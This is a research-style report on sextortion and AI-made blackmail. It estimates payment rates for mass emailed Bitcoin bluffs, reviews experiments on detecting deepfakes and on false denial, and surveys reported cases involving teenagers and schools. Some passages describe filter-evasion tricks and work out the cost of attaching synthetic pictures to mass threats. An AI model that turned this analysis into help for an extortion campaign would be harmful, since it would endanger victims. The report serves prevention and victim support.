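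These figures don't show whether paying or refusing puts victims at greater risk. Victims who pay may face repeated demands, while those who refuse may spend days waiting for the images to appear. In 38% of the hotline reports with chat logs, extorters exaggerated the consequences of exposure or threatened to ruin the victim's life, often in the same words they had used with other victims. According to a news account cited by Thorn, extorters told one boy who later died that his parents wouldn't love him and that he would never get into college or find a job.

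Telling victims not to pay doesn't address that fear. Advisers can also tell victims that strangers usually don't carry out these threats, but shouldn't promise that they never do. They also need to explain what to do if the images get out and offer victims someone to talk to that same evening. In Thorn's survey, one in seven victims had told nobody and only 23% had told a parent.

Through Report Remove, a child can submit an image anonymously, even before anyone has shared it, and can talk to a Childline counsellor. If the image is illegal, the IWF creates a hash, a digital fingerprint that participating companies can use to recognise and block the file. This weakens the threat without the child having to pay. It can't block the image in every private message, and *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks* showed that software can recreate images from some hashes, although services had told users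 this was impossible. That is a privacy risk, but a small one for a child whose extorter already has the picture.

Adults who refuse often get little help afterwards. Police followed up with only 24% of the 127 British helpline clients, and their cases led to one conviction. Those who block the extorter may never find out whether the images were sent to anyone, and the helpline found that this uncertainty prolonged their distress.

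Advice also has to reach people who have already paid. If a campaign presents payment as the victim's mistake, a teenager who sent a gift card an hour ago has one more reason to hide what happened. He needs to hear that he can stop paying now and still get help.

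## Mass emailed bluffs: extortion at almost no cost per victim

Most sextortionists have to win a stranger's trust, or already know the victim, before they have anything to threaten with. Since 2018 other criminals have skipped this step by emailing millions of people, claiming that a virus filmed them through their webcams while they watched pornography. The emails threaten to send the video to everyone the recipient knows unless the recipient pays in Bitcoin within a few days. Because no video exists, Edwards and Hollely class these senders as a separate type of offender. The bluff costs almost nothing to make, so these emails are the best available precedent for AI-scaled extortion, although the senders managed it without AI.

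Many of these emails quote one of the recipient's passwords as proof. Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti (2019), in *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies*, checked about 158,000 of these passwords against 21 public data breaches and found 51% of them. Some senders also forge the "From" line so that the email seems to come from the recipient's account.

### How many recipients pay

Paquet-Clouston and colleagues studied 4,340,736 sextortion emails, nearly all caught by one company's spam filter between October 2018 and February 2019. Senders vary their wording to get past filters, so the researchers compared the last 50 words of each email, where the payment instructions usually are. They grouped emails with matching endings, merged groups with similar endings, and read an example from each group. That left 96 groups about sextortion, which they sorted into 35 campaigns.

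The emails contained 12,533 Bitcoin addresses, of which only 245 had ever received money, according to Bitcoin's public ledger. To find other addresses belonging to the same senders, the researchers looked for transactions that spent from two or more addresses. Such a transaction needs the private key to each address, so one person or group probably controls them all. The researchers dropped two enormous clusters of addresses, one of which belonged to the exchange Luno and had taken in $2.2 billion from its customers. They also removed transfers between the senders' own addresses and payments well outside the range of sums demanded.

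After filtering, 2,346 payments worth $1.35 million remained, made between June 2018 and April 2019. A stricter filter left 2,252, worth $1.30 million. The average payment was about $577, and 88% of the money went to addresses linked to a single owner. That owner may be a botnet operator (someone who controls thousands of infected computers and rents them out to send spam) who also handles the money for clients.

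Dividing payments by emails gives about 540 payers per million emails and 31 cents of revenue per email. These figures are far too high because the filter blocked every email in the dataset, so the people who paid must have received other copies, which nobody counted.

The paper's cost estimate, which gives a more realistic figure, assumes that the senders rented a botnet for $10,000 a month, enough to send 100 million emails. At full capacity for 11 months, they would have sent 1.1 billion emails, with about two recipients per million paying and revenue of about an eighth of a cent per email.

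Symantec's *The Revival and Rise of Email Extortion Scams* (2019) reports that the company blocked 289 million extortion emails in the first five months of 2019. In May, the 5,000 Bitcoin addresses it saw most often received 243 payments, worth about $106,000. That is roughly four or five payments per million emails, based on the average number blocked each month. Symantec did not see all the emails or addresses, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

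*In the Footsteps of a Sextortion Campaign* (Mansharov and Bukhteyev, 2019) describes Phorpiex, a botnet of more than 500,000 infected computers. About 150 people paid a total of $110,000 in five months, and the botnet's largest campaigns could reach 27 million addresses. If each address received one email, between five and six of every million recipients paid.

Spam services charged between $100 and $500 per million emails, according to a study that Paquet-Clouston and colleagues cite. If each payer sends $577, a sender needs between 0.17 and 0.87 payers per million emails to break even. At the lower price, that is one payer for almost six million emails.

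| Data | Payers per million emails | Revenue per million emails |
|---|---|---|
| Paquet-Clouston and colleagues, counting only the emails in the dataset | 540 (far too high) | $310,000 |
| Paquet-Clouston and colleagues, assuming 100 million emails a month | 2 | $1,200 |
| Symantec, May 2019 | 4–5 | $1,800–2,300 |
| Phorpiex, assuming one email per address | 5–6 | $4,100 |
| Break-even | 0.17–0.87 | $100–500 |

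The Phorpiex estimate is the most fragile. Cisco Talos (2018), the research arm of the technology company Cisco, found that senders emailed each address in its sample almost 15 times on average. If Phorpiex did the same, it had about 0.4 payers per million emails, which would cover the lower price but not the higher one. However, Phorpiex was itself a botnet, so it didn't need to rent one.

If two people in every million pay, the sender still earns about 12 times the lower sending cost. To make the emails unprofitable, a public campaign would have to persuade more than nine in ten of those payers to refuse, and nobody knows who they are. Persuading everyone else would not reduce the senders' income, because they already don't pay.

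Mass emailed bluffs bring in little money but persist because they are cheap to send. In *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations*, Gomez, van Liebergen and Caballero (2023) applied one method to the known Bitcoin addresses for several crimes and estimated revenue of $1.5 million from sextortion emails and $115.5 million from ransomware.

### Whether fewer people pay now

Two weeks after the first wave of these emails, Rick Wanner predicted in *Sextortion - Follow the Money* (2018), a short report for the SANS Internet Storm Center, that press coverage would soon lead to diminishing returns for the senders. Instead, the Bitcoin addresses that Paquet-Clouston and colleagues traced received more in October 2018 ($337,000) than in any other month.

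A year later, *Sextortion: Follow the Money - The Final Chapter* (Wanner, 2019) listed 563 reported addresses, 90 of which had received 497 payments worth more than $785,000. By the SANS Internet Storm Center's *Sextortion Update* in 2020, the totals had barely changed, at 568 addresses and nearly $800,000. But Sophos' *Following the money in a massive “sextortion” spam scheme* recorded $473,000 in payments to a different set of addresses between September 2019 and January 2020, so the flat totals don't show that the scheme had ended.

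In *Do sextortion scams still work in 2025?*, Kopriva (2025) found that six of 15 payment addresses (40%) in emails from the previous 12 months had received nothing. *A quick look at sextortion at scale* (Kopriva, 2025) added a much larger collection shared by a reader, for a total of 1,909 emails with 205 addresses, sent between June 2021 and August 2025. Of those addresses, 57 (28%) had received nothing. Kopriva hoped that the higher share in the recent sample meant people were becoming less willing to pay. Johannes Ullrich, who presents the centre's podcast, thought a decline made sense because people keep getting the same message.

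The difference is too small to show this. If 27% of addresses had always gone unpaid, as in the rest of the collection, chance alone would produce six or more unpaid addresses in a sample of 15 about one time in five.

The share of addresses that receive money is also a poor measure of success, as a longer comparison makes clear.

| Data | Period | Addresses | Share that received money |
|---|---|---|---|
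| Cisco Talos | August–October 2018 | 58,611 | 0.1% |
| Paquet-Clouston and colleagues | 2018–2019 | 12,533 | 2% |
| Wanner | 2018–2019 | 563 | 16% |
| Sophos | September 2019–January 2020 | Nearly 50,000 | 0.7% |
| Kopriva | June 2021–August 2025 | 205 | 72% |

The increase in the table is more likely to come from later senders putting each address in many more messages than from the emails becoming hundreds of times more successful. The Talos sample had a new address for every four emails. An address that goes to four people will almost never receive a payment, while one that goes to a million probably will. Sophos overlooked this when it concluded from its 0.7% that about half a percent of each batch of emails persuaded someone to pay.

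To measure how often the emails succeed, researchers would need to know how many carried each payment address. The Bitcoin ledger doesn't record that or what each payment was for. Cisco Talos found one address both in sextortion emails and in a scam that offered a custom explicit video for $100. Kopriva acknowledged that some of the payments might be unrelated to sextortion, and valued the bitcoins at their September 2025 price, which overstates what people paid when Bitcoin was cheaper.

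Tracing errors can be very large in either direction. Wanner added up the wallets that the sextortion money seemed to have moved to, got almost $69 billion, and withdrew the figure within a day after hearing that some of the wallets were legitimate. Gomez and colleagues show the opposite error with DeadBolt, a ransomware strain. Using only the 34 paid addresses that internet scans had found, they would have estimated its revenue at $63,000, but a nearly complete count came to $2.47 million.

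### Switching to other threats

In December 2018 some of the same senders emailed American schools, universities and news outlets, claiming to have planted bombs and demanding $20,000. Cisco Talos found 17 Bitcoin addresses in these emails, two of which had received money, less than a dollar each. By late on the day of the bomb threats, the senders had gone back to threatening individuals, this time with acid attacks. They had received no money for the acid threats when Talos published its findings.

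Near-total refusal pushed the attackers to a new threat within hours. This shift to another method took them little more than the time needed to write a new message. The bomb threats earned nothing but still did harm, because organisations evacuated buildings and called the police.

Phorpiex may be an example of displacement from a more serious crime. It used to distribute the GandCrab ransomware, and Mansharov and Bukhteyev suggest that it may have taken up sextortion because GandCrab had shut down. A botnet can earn $22,000 a month from bluffs while it has no malware to distribute.

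### What reduced the harm

Spam filters probably prevented more payments than any advice to refuse. In the break-even formula, a blocked email has the same effect as a refusal, since the sender has paid to send it and earns nothing, but filters also protect the few people who would have paid. At two payers per million and the lower sending price, filters would have to stop about 92% of the emails that now get through before senders lost money.

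Nobody has published the share of these extortion emails that reaches an inbox, so it is unknown how much spam filters help. Senders clearly think filters matter, because they work hard to evade them. Symantec and Sophos describe emails with invisible characters between the letters, Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, and Bitcoin addresses hidden in PDF attachments. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues recommend flagging any email that contains a cryptocurrency address and comes from a known botnet.

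Familiarity with the trick must help some recipients, but the figures that seem to show this are weak evidence. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre said in 2025 that reports of such threats had risen from about 20 to more than 80 a quarter, and that nobody who reported one had paid. FORSMILE's *【「ビットコインで払え」と脅すメールが届いたら】払わず、返信せず、削除する* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology blog, says that Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency handled 19 enquiries between July and September 2026 and knew of no payments. But if only a few recipients in a million pay, a sample of 80 would probably contain no payers even if nobody had heard of the trick. The New Zealand centre also says that people who took the threat seriously may be too embarrassed to report it.

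The emails have continued despite eight years of warnings. A British government service for reporting suspicious emails received 133 reports of them in February 2025 and 2,924 in March, according to Wrotham Parish Council's *Action Fraud Alert* (2025). *Neue E-Mail-Kampagne von Porno-Erpressern* (Wedekind, 2026) describes a new wave in Germany in June 2026.

No study seems to have measured what happens to these emails after police or companies shut down a botnet. By the same arithmetic, a shutdown that raised the price of sending from $100 to $1,000 per million emails would lift the break-even rate to 1.7 payers per million, close to the estimated payment rate. Arrests might achieve more, because the number of people involved is probably small. A study by the security company Barracuda and Columbia University, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Fewer Than 100 Scammers Responsible For Global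 Email Extortion*, found that 100 Bitcoin addresses appeared in about 80% of 300,000 extortion emails. The exact number of people is uncertain because one sender can use many addresses and several senders can share one.

### Where the precedent stops

Refusing to pay is safe because the emailed threat is empty. Japan's agency knows of no case in which a sender released a video because the recipient didn't pay. Refusing is riskier when the extorter has a synthetic picture, because they can send it to the victim's family.

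The picture may also frighten more people into paying if they expect others to believe it. If making a picture costs one cent, adding one to each of a million emails costs $10,000, which about 17 extra payers would cover at $577 each. Among the Australian adolescents who faced a financial demand, often from someone who really had an image of them, 18% paid. The payment rate for fake pictures could be a tiny fraction of that and still be far above break-even.

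Email is also unusually easy to filter, because the same few templates go out millions of times. A message sent through a social media account, with different wording for each person, would be harder to catch. Grouping emails by their last 50 words, as the researchers did, would probably fail if software wrote every message from scratch.

The demands were small enough for one person to pay without asking anybody. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues found that senders asked for an average of $745 in English and $249 in Spanish, and the $20,000 bomb threats failed completely. The emails are therefore much better evidence about threats against individuals than against companies.

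These senders also ran their campaigns inefficiently. They used the same payment addresses for different threats and languages, so they couldn't tell which earned the most, and they didn't ask for more money when they had the recipient's password. In the campaigns that Cisco Talos studied, the demand was a random multiple of $1,000, from $1,000 to $7,000. An extorter who gave each version of the threat its own address could learn within days which versions people pay and drop the rest.

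## Experiments on fake material: whether people believe it, and whether denial works

The senders of mass-emailed bluffs had no video, but an extortionist with image software can attach a convincing picture to every threat. People have made two opposite predictions about how this affects blackmail.

One argument is that fakes weaken extortion. If software can put anybody into a compromising picture, a picture proves very little, and the victim can tell people so. People with real secrets benefit too, because they can call genuine evidence fake, an advantage Chesney and Citron named the liar's dividend. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which discusses war crimes trials, points out that such a denial can be useful even if it convinces nobody, since it delays proceedings and forces expensive disputes between experts. Paying also achieves little when the extorter,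 or anyone else, can make the picture again in minutes.

The other prediction is that fakes strengthen blackmail. An extorter no longer needs a victim who has done something embarrassing, so anyone with a photograph online is a possible target. Viewers may believe the picture, and a sexual fake may harm the victim even if they don't. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, argues that the main harm comes from making and circulating sexual images of people without their consent, whether or not anyone is deceived.

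The first argument is mostly about what victims get by paying, and the second is mostly about the harm exposure would do, so a fake could frighten more people into paying even though paying gets them less.

### What a payment is worth

The value of paying is the harm a victim can expect if they refuse, minus the harm they can expect if they pay. Suppose a victim would give up $20,000 to keep a fake picture from their family and colleagues, and the extorter publishes it 10% of the time if the victim refuses and 4% if the victim pays. The expected harm is $2,000 if the victim refuses and $800 if they pay, so paying is worth $1,200. A victim who thinks only of themselves should therefore meet an $800 demand.

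I have to invent these figures, but they show how much each part of the argument matters.

| What changes | Expected harm if the victim refuses | Expected harm if the victim pays | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2,000 | $800 | $1,200 |
| Somebody else has a 50% chance of publishing a similar fake anyway | $11,000 | $10,400 | $600 |
| The extorter has a 60% chance of demanding another $800, which the victim pays | $2,000 | $1,280 | $720 |
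| Viewers' doubts halve the harm | $1,000 | $400 | $600 |
| Viewers' doubts halve only the $8,000 of harm that depends on belief | $1,600 | $640 | $960 |

The second row assumes that a second fake does no extra harm. In that row, copies that are easy to make halve the value of paying because somebody else is quite likely to publish one. If that chance were 5%, paying would still be worth $1,140. Whether anyone else wants to make another picture therefore matters more than how easy it is, and a teenager's classmates are more likely to want to than strangers are.

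If the chance of a further demand is 60%, paying is worth less than the $800 price. At 27%, the lowest rate in the sextortion data, paying would be worth $984. Disbelief matters most when all of the harm depends on people believing the picture. If $12,000 of the harm comes from humiliation the victim would suffer even if nobody believed it, the victim still has a reason to pay.

### Whether people can spot a fake

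Most people can't tell good fakes from real material. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* combines 137 results from 56 papers, with 86,155 participants, and finds that overall, people did not do significantly better than guessing. An earlier version, *As good as chance*, puts accuracy for audio at 62%, with a margin of error from 38% to 83%. Training may help a little, though Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) advise caution about its practical value. Their paper, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, reports 62.2% accuracy in experiments that tried to improve people's detection of fake faces.

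Recent experiments give similar results. Participants in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) were right 54% of the time, and needed more than ten seconds per image to do meaningfully better than chance. Many came from the researchers' own networks and probably knew more about AI than most people. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 listeners each judged 16 recordings of scam calls and averaged 37.5% correct, which is worse than guessing. The sample is tiny, and listeners' scores ranged from 2 to 14 correct answers.

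Knowing about fakes doesn't seem to be enough to spot them. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) cites an experiment in which neither awareness nor a financial reward made people better at detecting deepfake videos. It also cites evidence that people judge some AI-made faces, especially white ones, to be human more often than real faces. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a large study across several countries in which people consistently rated AI-made media as more likely to be human-made.

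Groups may detect fakes better than individuals. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studied a Reddit forum whose members examine suspicious material together, but the victim of a fake sexual picture is unlikely to post it there for strangers to inspect. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, found that people outperformed automated detectors on such videos, and that combining the two worked best.

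People's difficulty telling real material from fake supports both predictions. Listeners in the scam-call experiment mistook human voices for AI and AI voices for human, so denying a real recording may be as easy as getting people to believe a fake one. When viewers can't judge from the picture, they have to rely on who sent it, what the victim says and what they already know about the victim. Detection experiments mostly leave out that information.

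### Judging someone by a video known to be fake

People who know that a video is fake often still treat it as evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made one deepfake in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admitted taking a bribe, and another in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. They also filmed real versions with actors. Some participants first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, some read a specific warning that the video they would see was a deepfake, and others got no warning.

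The table gives the share of participants who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, fake | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| Official, real | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Influencer, fake | 88% | Not tested | 56% |
| Influencer, real | 83% | Not tested | 79% |

When noise from a slot machine hid the official's confession, only 10% thought him guilty because of the video. Measured against that baseline, the specific warning removed about half of the fake's effect. In an earlier experiment with the same fake, 54% of the people who accepted that it was a deepfake still relied on it to find him guilty. Participants who read the specific warning, whether or not they accepted it, also rated him less suitable for public office than people who couldn't hear the confession did.

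Each group had only 34 to 100 people, and the official was fictional. Some participants may have treated the video as part of a story in which he was guilty, and Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule this out. Colleagues of a real official would have other evidence to judge by.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British adults. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a fictional politician of being the driver. A warning reduced belief in his guilt, but not to the level of people who saw no video in either experiment. The warning accounted for about 13% of the otherwise unexplained variation in guilt ratings in the first experiment and 6% in the second. Telling people that the witness had fraud convictions had a larger effect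 in the second experiment. The two together only roughly halved the video's influence.

The researchers suggest that a warning leaves people without an explanation of what happened, so they fall back on the accusation. If so, a victim might do better to explain who made the picture and why than to only call it fake. Spearing and colleagues recommend testing such explanations.

Experiments using fakes of real politicians also find harm. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) tested fake scandals about sex, corruption and prejudice on 2,085 people. Fake videos substantially damaged politicians' reputations, while text alone did not, and journalists' fact checks reduced the damage. In *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, a deepfake worsened participants' views of a politician even though they found it hardly credible.

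PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults. In the American version, a fake video showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who stormed the US Capitol. Viewers thought less of the politicians even when they doubted the video, and fact checks didn't restore their opinions. Most of the effect faded within a week. The two studies had different results for fact checks, possibly because they used different scandals. The fading matters more to a blackmail victim, because it suggests that one viewing of a dubious video does little lasting damage to a well-known person.

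### Sexual fakes

A sexual fake can do harm whether or not the person did what it shows. Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, found that labelling deepfakes as fictional made Americans consider most of them less wrongful, but not the pornographic ones. Eaton et al. (2025) showed 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia digitally generated nude images of supposed victims of different races and sexes. Participants thought the women suffered more harm than the men. In a Thorn survey cited in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), 84% of teenagers and young adults recognised that deepfake nudes harm the people in them.

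These results show that onlookers sympathise with the victims, not that they think less of them. Widespread sympathy might reduce the damage to a victim's reputation, but it can't undo the humiliation of knowing that classmates or colleagues have seen the picture.

Victims also worry that people will believe fake material. *There is nothing fake about the harm* reports interviews with victims, including a woman whose fake sexual images had been posted on a fake OnlyFans page. She said that "some people actually do think that this is something I'm pursuing" and feared for her career. Another said she was embarrassed when her mother began receiving messages about the pictures. Interviews can't show how common these experiences are. In both cases, though, the harm came from particular people seeing the pictures, which a general warning about deepfakes would not have prevented.

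### Whether denial works

The main test of the liar's dividend is Schiff, Schiff and Bueno's *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). In five experiments, 15,287 American adults read or watched a report of a real politician making an embarrassing or insensitive remark, then read a response written by the researchers. In some versions, the politician falsely called the report misinformation and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or accused opponents of a smear.

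When the politician's remark was reported in writing, both kinds of false denial raised support compared with silence, by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations, which the researchers consider a meaningful gain. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. In another, the share who believed the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%, though earlier experiments with a vaguer question found no clear change in belief.

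False denials mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests found a gain, which was 0.14 standard deviations and came when the politician blamed opponents just after the 2022 elections. When the evidence was a written report, claiming misinformation beat apologizing by 0.10 standard deviations but was not significantly better than a plain denial. The researchers acknowledge that the liar's dividend may be no larger than the benefit liars have always had. In another experiment, fact-checking could eliminate the gain.

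Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, reached a different conclusion about video. They showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. The two politicians' leadership ratings were 4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale after the false claim, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. The type of response explained 22% of the variation in ratings that remained after accounting for the experiment's other factors, a large effect.

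The experiment had no group in which the politician said nothing, so much of that gap may be a penalty for apologising. An apology for being drunk at work confirms the accusation, and almost any other response might have looked better. Participants found the video more suspicious after the false denial, but this explained only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings.

Clark and Lewandowsky also tested false denials by putting the specific warning on real videos. It cut the share who found the official guilty from 90% to 66%, but the share for the influencer only from 83% to 79% (see the table above). The drop was larger for both fakes, but the groups were too small to show that an accurate warning works better than a false one. If it does, innocent victims have an advantage over liars, perhaps because flaws in a fake video support the victim's denial.

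Denial also works better with people who want to believe it. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) found that people often mistook real scandal videos for deepfakes when the politician belonged to their own party. Friends of a private person might make the same mistake out of loyalty, but these experiments didn't test how people judge their friends.

Most of this evidence predates the best current image and video tools. In the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in early 2021 to 8% in late 2022. The same researchers suggest in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024) that denials may become more effective as awareness grows. That would help people whose real images an extorter holds and give them less reason to pay.

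### How people decide whether to pay

Research on the decision to pay has concentrated on ransomware. *An investigation of individual willingness to pay ransomware* (2022) surveyed a representative sample of 1,798 people in Britain. According to De Montfort University's *Biggest survey into ransomware profiles who is more likely to pay demands*, 77% said they would refuse a £300 demand, either on principle or because they didn't trust the criminals. People who worried more about data leaks were more willing to pay. Threats to release pictures exploit the same worry, so the share who would pay to prevent exposure may be higher than the 23% who would pay to unlock files.

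Hypothetical answers may also overstate how willing people are to negotiate with criminals. *Negotiating, Paying, and Reporting After Ransomware Victimisation*, from The Hague University of Applied Sciences, reports on a Dutch survey of 4,082 citizens and 2,501 entrepreneurs. People who had never suffered an attack were more willing to negotiate in an imagined one than actual victims had been. None of the citizens or freelancers who had been victims had negotiated.

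Willingness to pay seems to depend heavily on trust in the criminals, which was the main influence when 93 people rated eight ransom messages modelled on well-known ransomware. An extorter with a fake picture has to persuade victims that he will keep a promise to delete it. Publicity about broken promises, of the kind that made companies stop paying to suppress stolen data, could therefore reduce payments even among victims who don't care about deterring attackers.

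Police records and negotiation transcripts suggest that ransomware victims pay more often when offered a large discount on a high demand than when given a low fixed price. Different victims received each kind of offer, so the discount may not be the cause. But an extorter who uses AI could easily test this by offering different discounts to thousands of people.

How much people value privacy also depends on how researchers ask. Gassmann et al. (2024) cite a laboratory experiment in which participants wanted four to five times as much money to sell personal information, such as their weight or number of sexual partners, as they would pay to protect it. If extortion threats work like being asked to pay for protection, victims may pay far less than the harm they expect. However, the information was much less damaging than a sexual picture sent to someone's parents, and participants faced no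 threat of its immediate release.

Voce and Morgan (2026), in *Victim decision-making during ransomware attacks*, conclude that ransomware victims can decide rationally even under great stress if they can get help to assess the risks and restore their data. A teenager whose extorter is counting down the minutes has neither the time nor that kind of help.

Less is known about how victims react to learning that others refuse. Hearing that most victims refuse might reassure a frightened person, especially alongside evidence that extorters rarely publish. Without that evidence, it might also make the person wonder whether the others' pictures got out. Helplines could test the message with and without the evidence, but no experiment seems to have done so with threats over fake images.

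### A teenager, an executive and an elected official

For a teenager, the evidence favours the second prediction about the harm, because classmates may not recognise a sexual fake, and recognising it wouldn't remove the humiliation. The first prediction is closer to the truth about payment, because the extorter can make another picture, often asks for more money, and usually has little reason to publish. A fake can therefore make a teenager more likely to pay without making payment a better choice. Refusal would cut extorters' income only if teenagers knew before the threat arrived that paying isn't the better choice.

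How well denial protects an executive depends on what the fake shows. If it shows a confession to bribery, the company can check its accounts and ask the executive where they were that day. People with that evidence should be harder to fool than the participants in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, who had only the video. Paying would gain the executive little and would look like an admission if it became known. A sexual fake causes more harm that an investigation can't undo. No experiment has tested how a board or an employer reacts to either kind of fake.

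Elected officials have the strongest case for denying a fake publicly and refusing to pay. Their supporters are inclined to believe them, journalists will check the material, and the damage from one fake political speech mostly faded within a week. Paying would also give the extorter a genuine secret, the payment itself. But damage that fades within a week is less reassuring in the last few days of an election campaign. The damage from a fake sex scandal may also last longer, and the study that included one doesn't establish how long.

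None of these experiments threatened participants and measured whether they paid to suppress a fake, or followed a private person for months after friends or employers had seen one. Researchers can't ethically send sexual fakes of volunteers to their families, but with the volunteers' consent they could make fake videos of them confessing to something harmless. Some volunteers could warn their friends before the video arrived, and others could deny it afterwards. This would show whether victims gain by telling people first, which would also weaken the extorter's threat.

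## Reported cases of AI-made threats against individuals, schools, firms and officials

The evidence on how victims respond to AI-made threats comes from cases that police, charities, journalists and AI companies have made public. These accounts usually include the demand but rarely whether the victim paid.

### Individuals

Many Canadian teenagers have paid after being threatened with fake nude pictures of themselves, according to Cybertip.ca, the national tipline for the online sexual exploitation of children. They would have known that the pictures were fake, which might be expected to make refusal easier. Desai (2026), in *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens*, describes the tipline's October 2026 warning that offenders increasingly threaten young people with fakes instead of first tricking them into sending explicit pictures. The tipline gave no figures for payment,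 and teenagers who have paid may be more likely to ask for help, so "many" could be a small share of those threatened.

British counts are more exact, but they cover suspected fake sexual images of children whether or not anyone used them for extortion. Since 2025, children reporting a sexual picture of themselves to Report Remove have been able to say they think it is fake. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, against 397 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be slightly more than double the 2025 total, though some of the increase may come from children getting used to the new question. Analysts confirmed illegal images in 268 of the 2026 reports and 221 of the 2025 ones.

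The Internet Watch Foundation's *New guidance for parents and carers* (2026) records 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The increase is evidence that the material has become much easier to produce, but most of it may have nothing to do with blackmail.

According to IANS's *Cyber extortionist arrested for blackmailing women using AI-morphed images* (2026), police in Delhi say that a stranger sent a 19-year-old woman an altered picture of herself and demanded 30,000 rupees to delete it. Her family paid. Months later he asked for more, and after some bargaining she sent another 10,000. He kept demanding money and pressed her for the contact details of other young women. She refused, the threats continued, and she went to the police, who arrested a 30-year-old man in June 2026. No court had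 tested these allegations at the time. If they are true, paying stopped the demands for only a few months, and the man sought new victims while still extorting this one.

Not all offenders demand money. James Strahler, an Ohio man, harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio (*Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). He demanded nude photographs from the women's mothers and threatened to circulate explicit images of their daughters if they refused. He also sent fake pornographic videos of one woman to her colleagues. Prosecutors did not say whether any of the mothers complied.

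The facts of this case are unusually well established because Strahler pleaded guilty in April 2026. Prosecutors believe he was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 American law against publishing intimate images, real or fake, without consent. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he received 15 years in prison. The break-even payment rate is irrelevant to someone like him, who spent months tormenting women he knew. Local police passed his case to the FBI, and his arrest stopped him, which refusing to pay could not have done.

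The FBI has also warned about strangers who use AI. In June 2023 it warned of sextortion with altered photographs, in December 2024 of criminals who clone a relative's voice to ask for emergency money or a ransom, and a year later of altered photographs that criminals send as proof of kidnappings that never happened. Refusing to pay for a fake kidnapping endangers no one, since there is no hostage, but the family can't be sure of that until they reach the missing person, so the extorter has to collect before then. Calling the relative is therefore a better defence than resolving never to pay, because few parents would keep that resolution if they thought they were hearing their child.

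### Schools

When blackmailers threaten a school with fake pictures of its pupils, the school decides whether to pay, but the pupils suffer if it refuses and the blackmailers carry out the threat. Refusing is therefore harder to justify to parents than when an organisation risks only its own data.

The UK Safer Internet Centre's *Schools given advice on image safety to keep ahead of threat* (2026) describes how blackmailers sent a British secondary school AI-made sexual images based on pupils' photographs from its website, and threatened to spread them unless the school paid. Police called in the Internet Watch Foundation, whose analysts confirmed that about 150 images were illegal and added their digital fingerprints to its blocking list. The centre did not name the school, give the sum demanded, or say whether the school paid.

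It advises other schools to have no contact with blackmailers and to call the police immediately, and warns that paying can be illegal in some circumstances. The planned British ban on ransomware payments covers schools, but it might not cover a demand like this one, which involved no ransomware.

The centre said in May 2026 that such incidents did not yet appear to be widespread. But a few days later, The Independent's *UK schools blackmailed with sexualised AI deepfakes of pupils, experts warn* (2026) reported that nearly a quarter of 250 teachers said the problem had already affected their school. The article doesn't identify who ran the survey, and "affected" could include a school that had only taken down its photographs. The results came out the same day that Aidos, a British start-up, launched a product that replaces pupils' faces in school photographs.

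A later survey by Aidos itself found an even higher figure, with 49% of 500 head teachers having dealt with a pupil's image being misused, manipulated or used in a blackmail attempt (Schools Week's *Heads ask for more help on how to conquer misuse*, 2026). Reposting a class photograph without permission might count as misuse, so the 49% could include very few cases of blackmail. In another survey, almost one in four secondary teachers said that a pupil at their school had made an AI-generated sexual image of a classmate (Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images*), but that question was about abuse among pupils, not outsiders demanding money.

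The law firm Browne Jacobson advises more than 1,300 schools. It received many enquiries after news of the blackmail case, but had not yet had to help any school that had received a threat, according to Schools Week's *More schools fear blackmail over pupil images posted online*. If blackmailers had threatened a quarter of those schools, there would have been more than 300 cases. Some schools might have gone only to the police, but surely not all of them.

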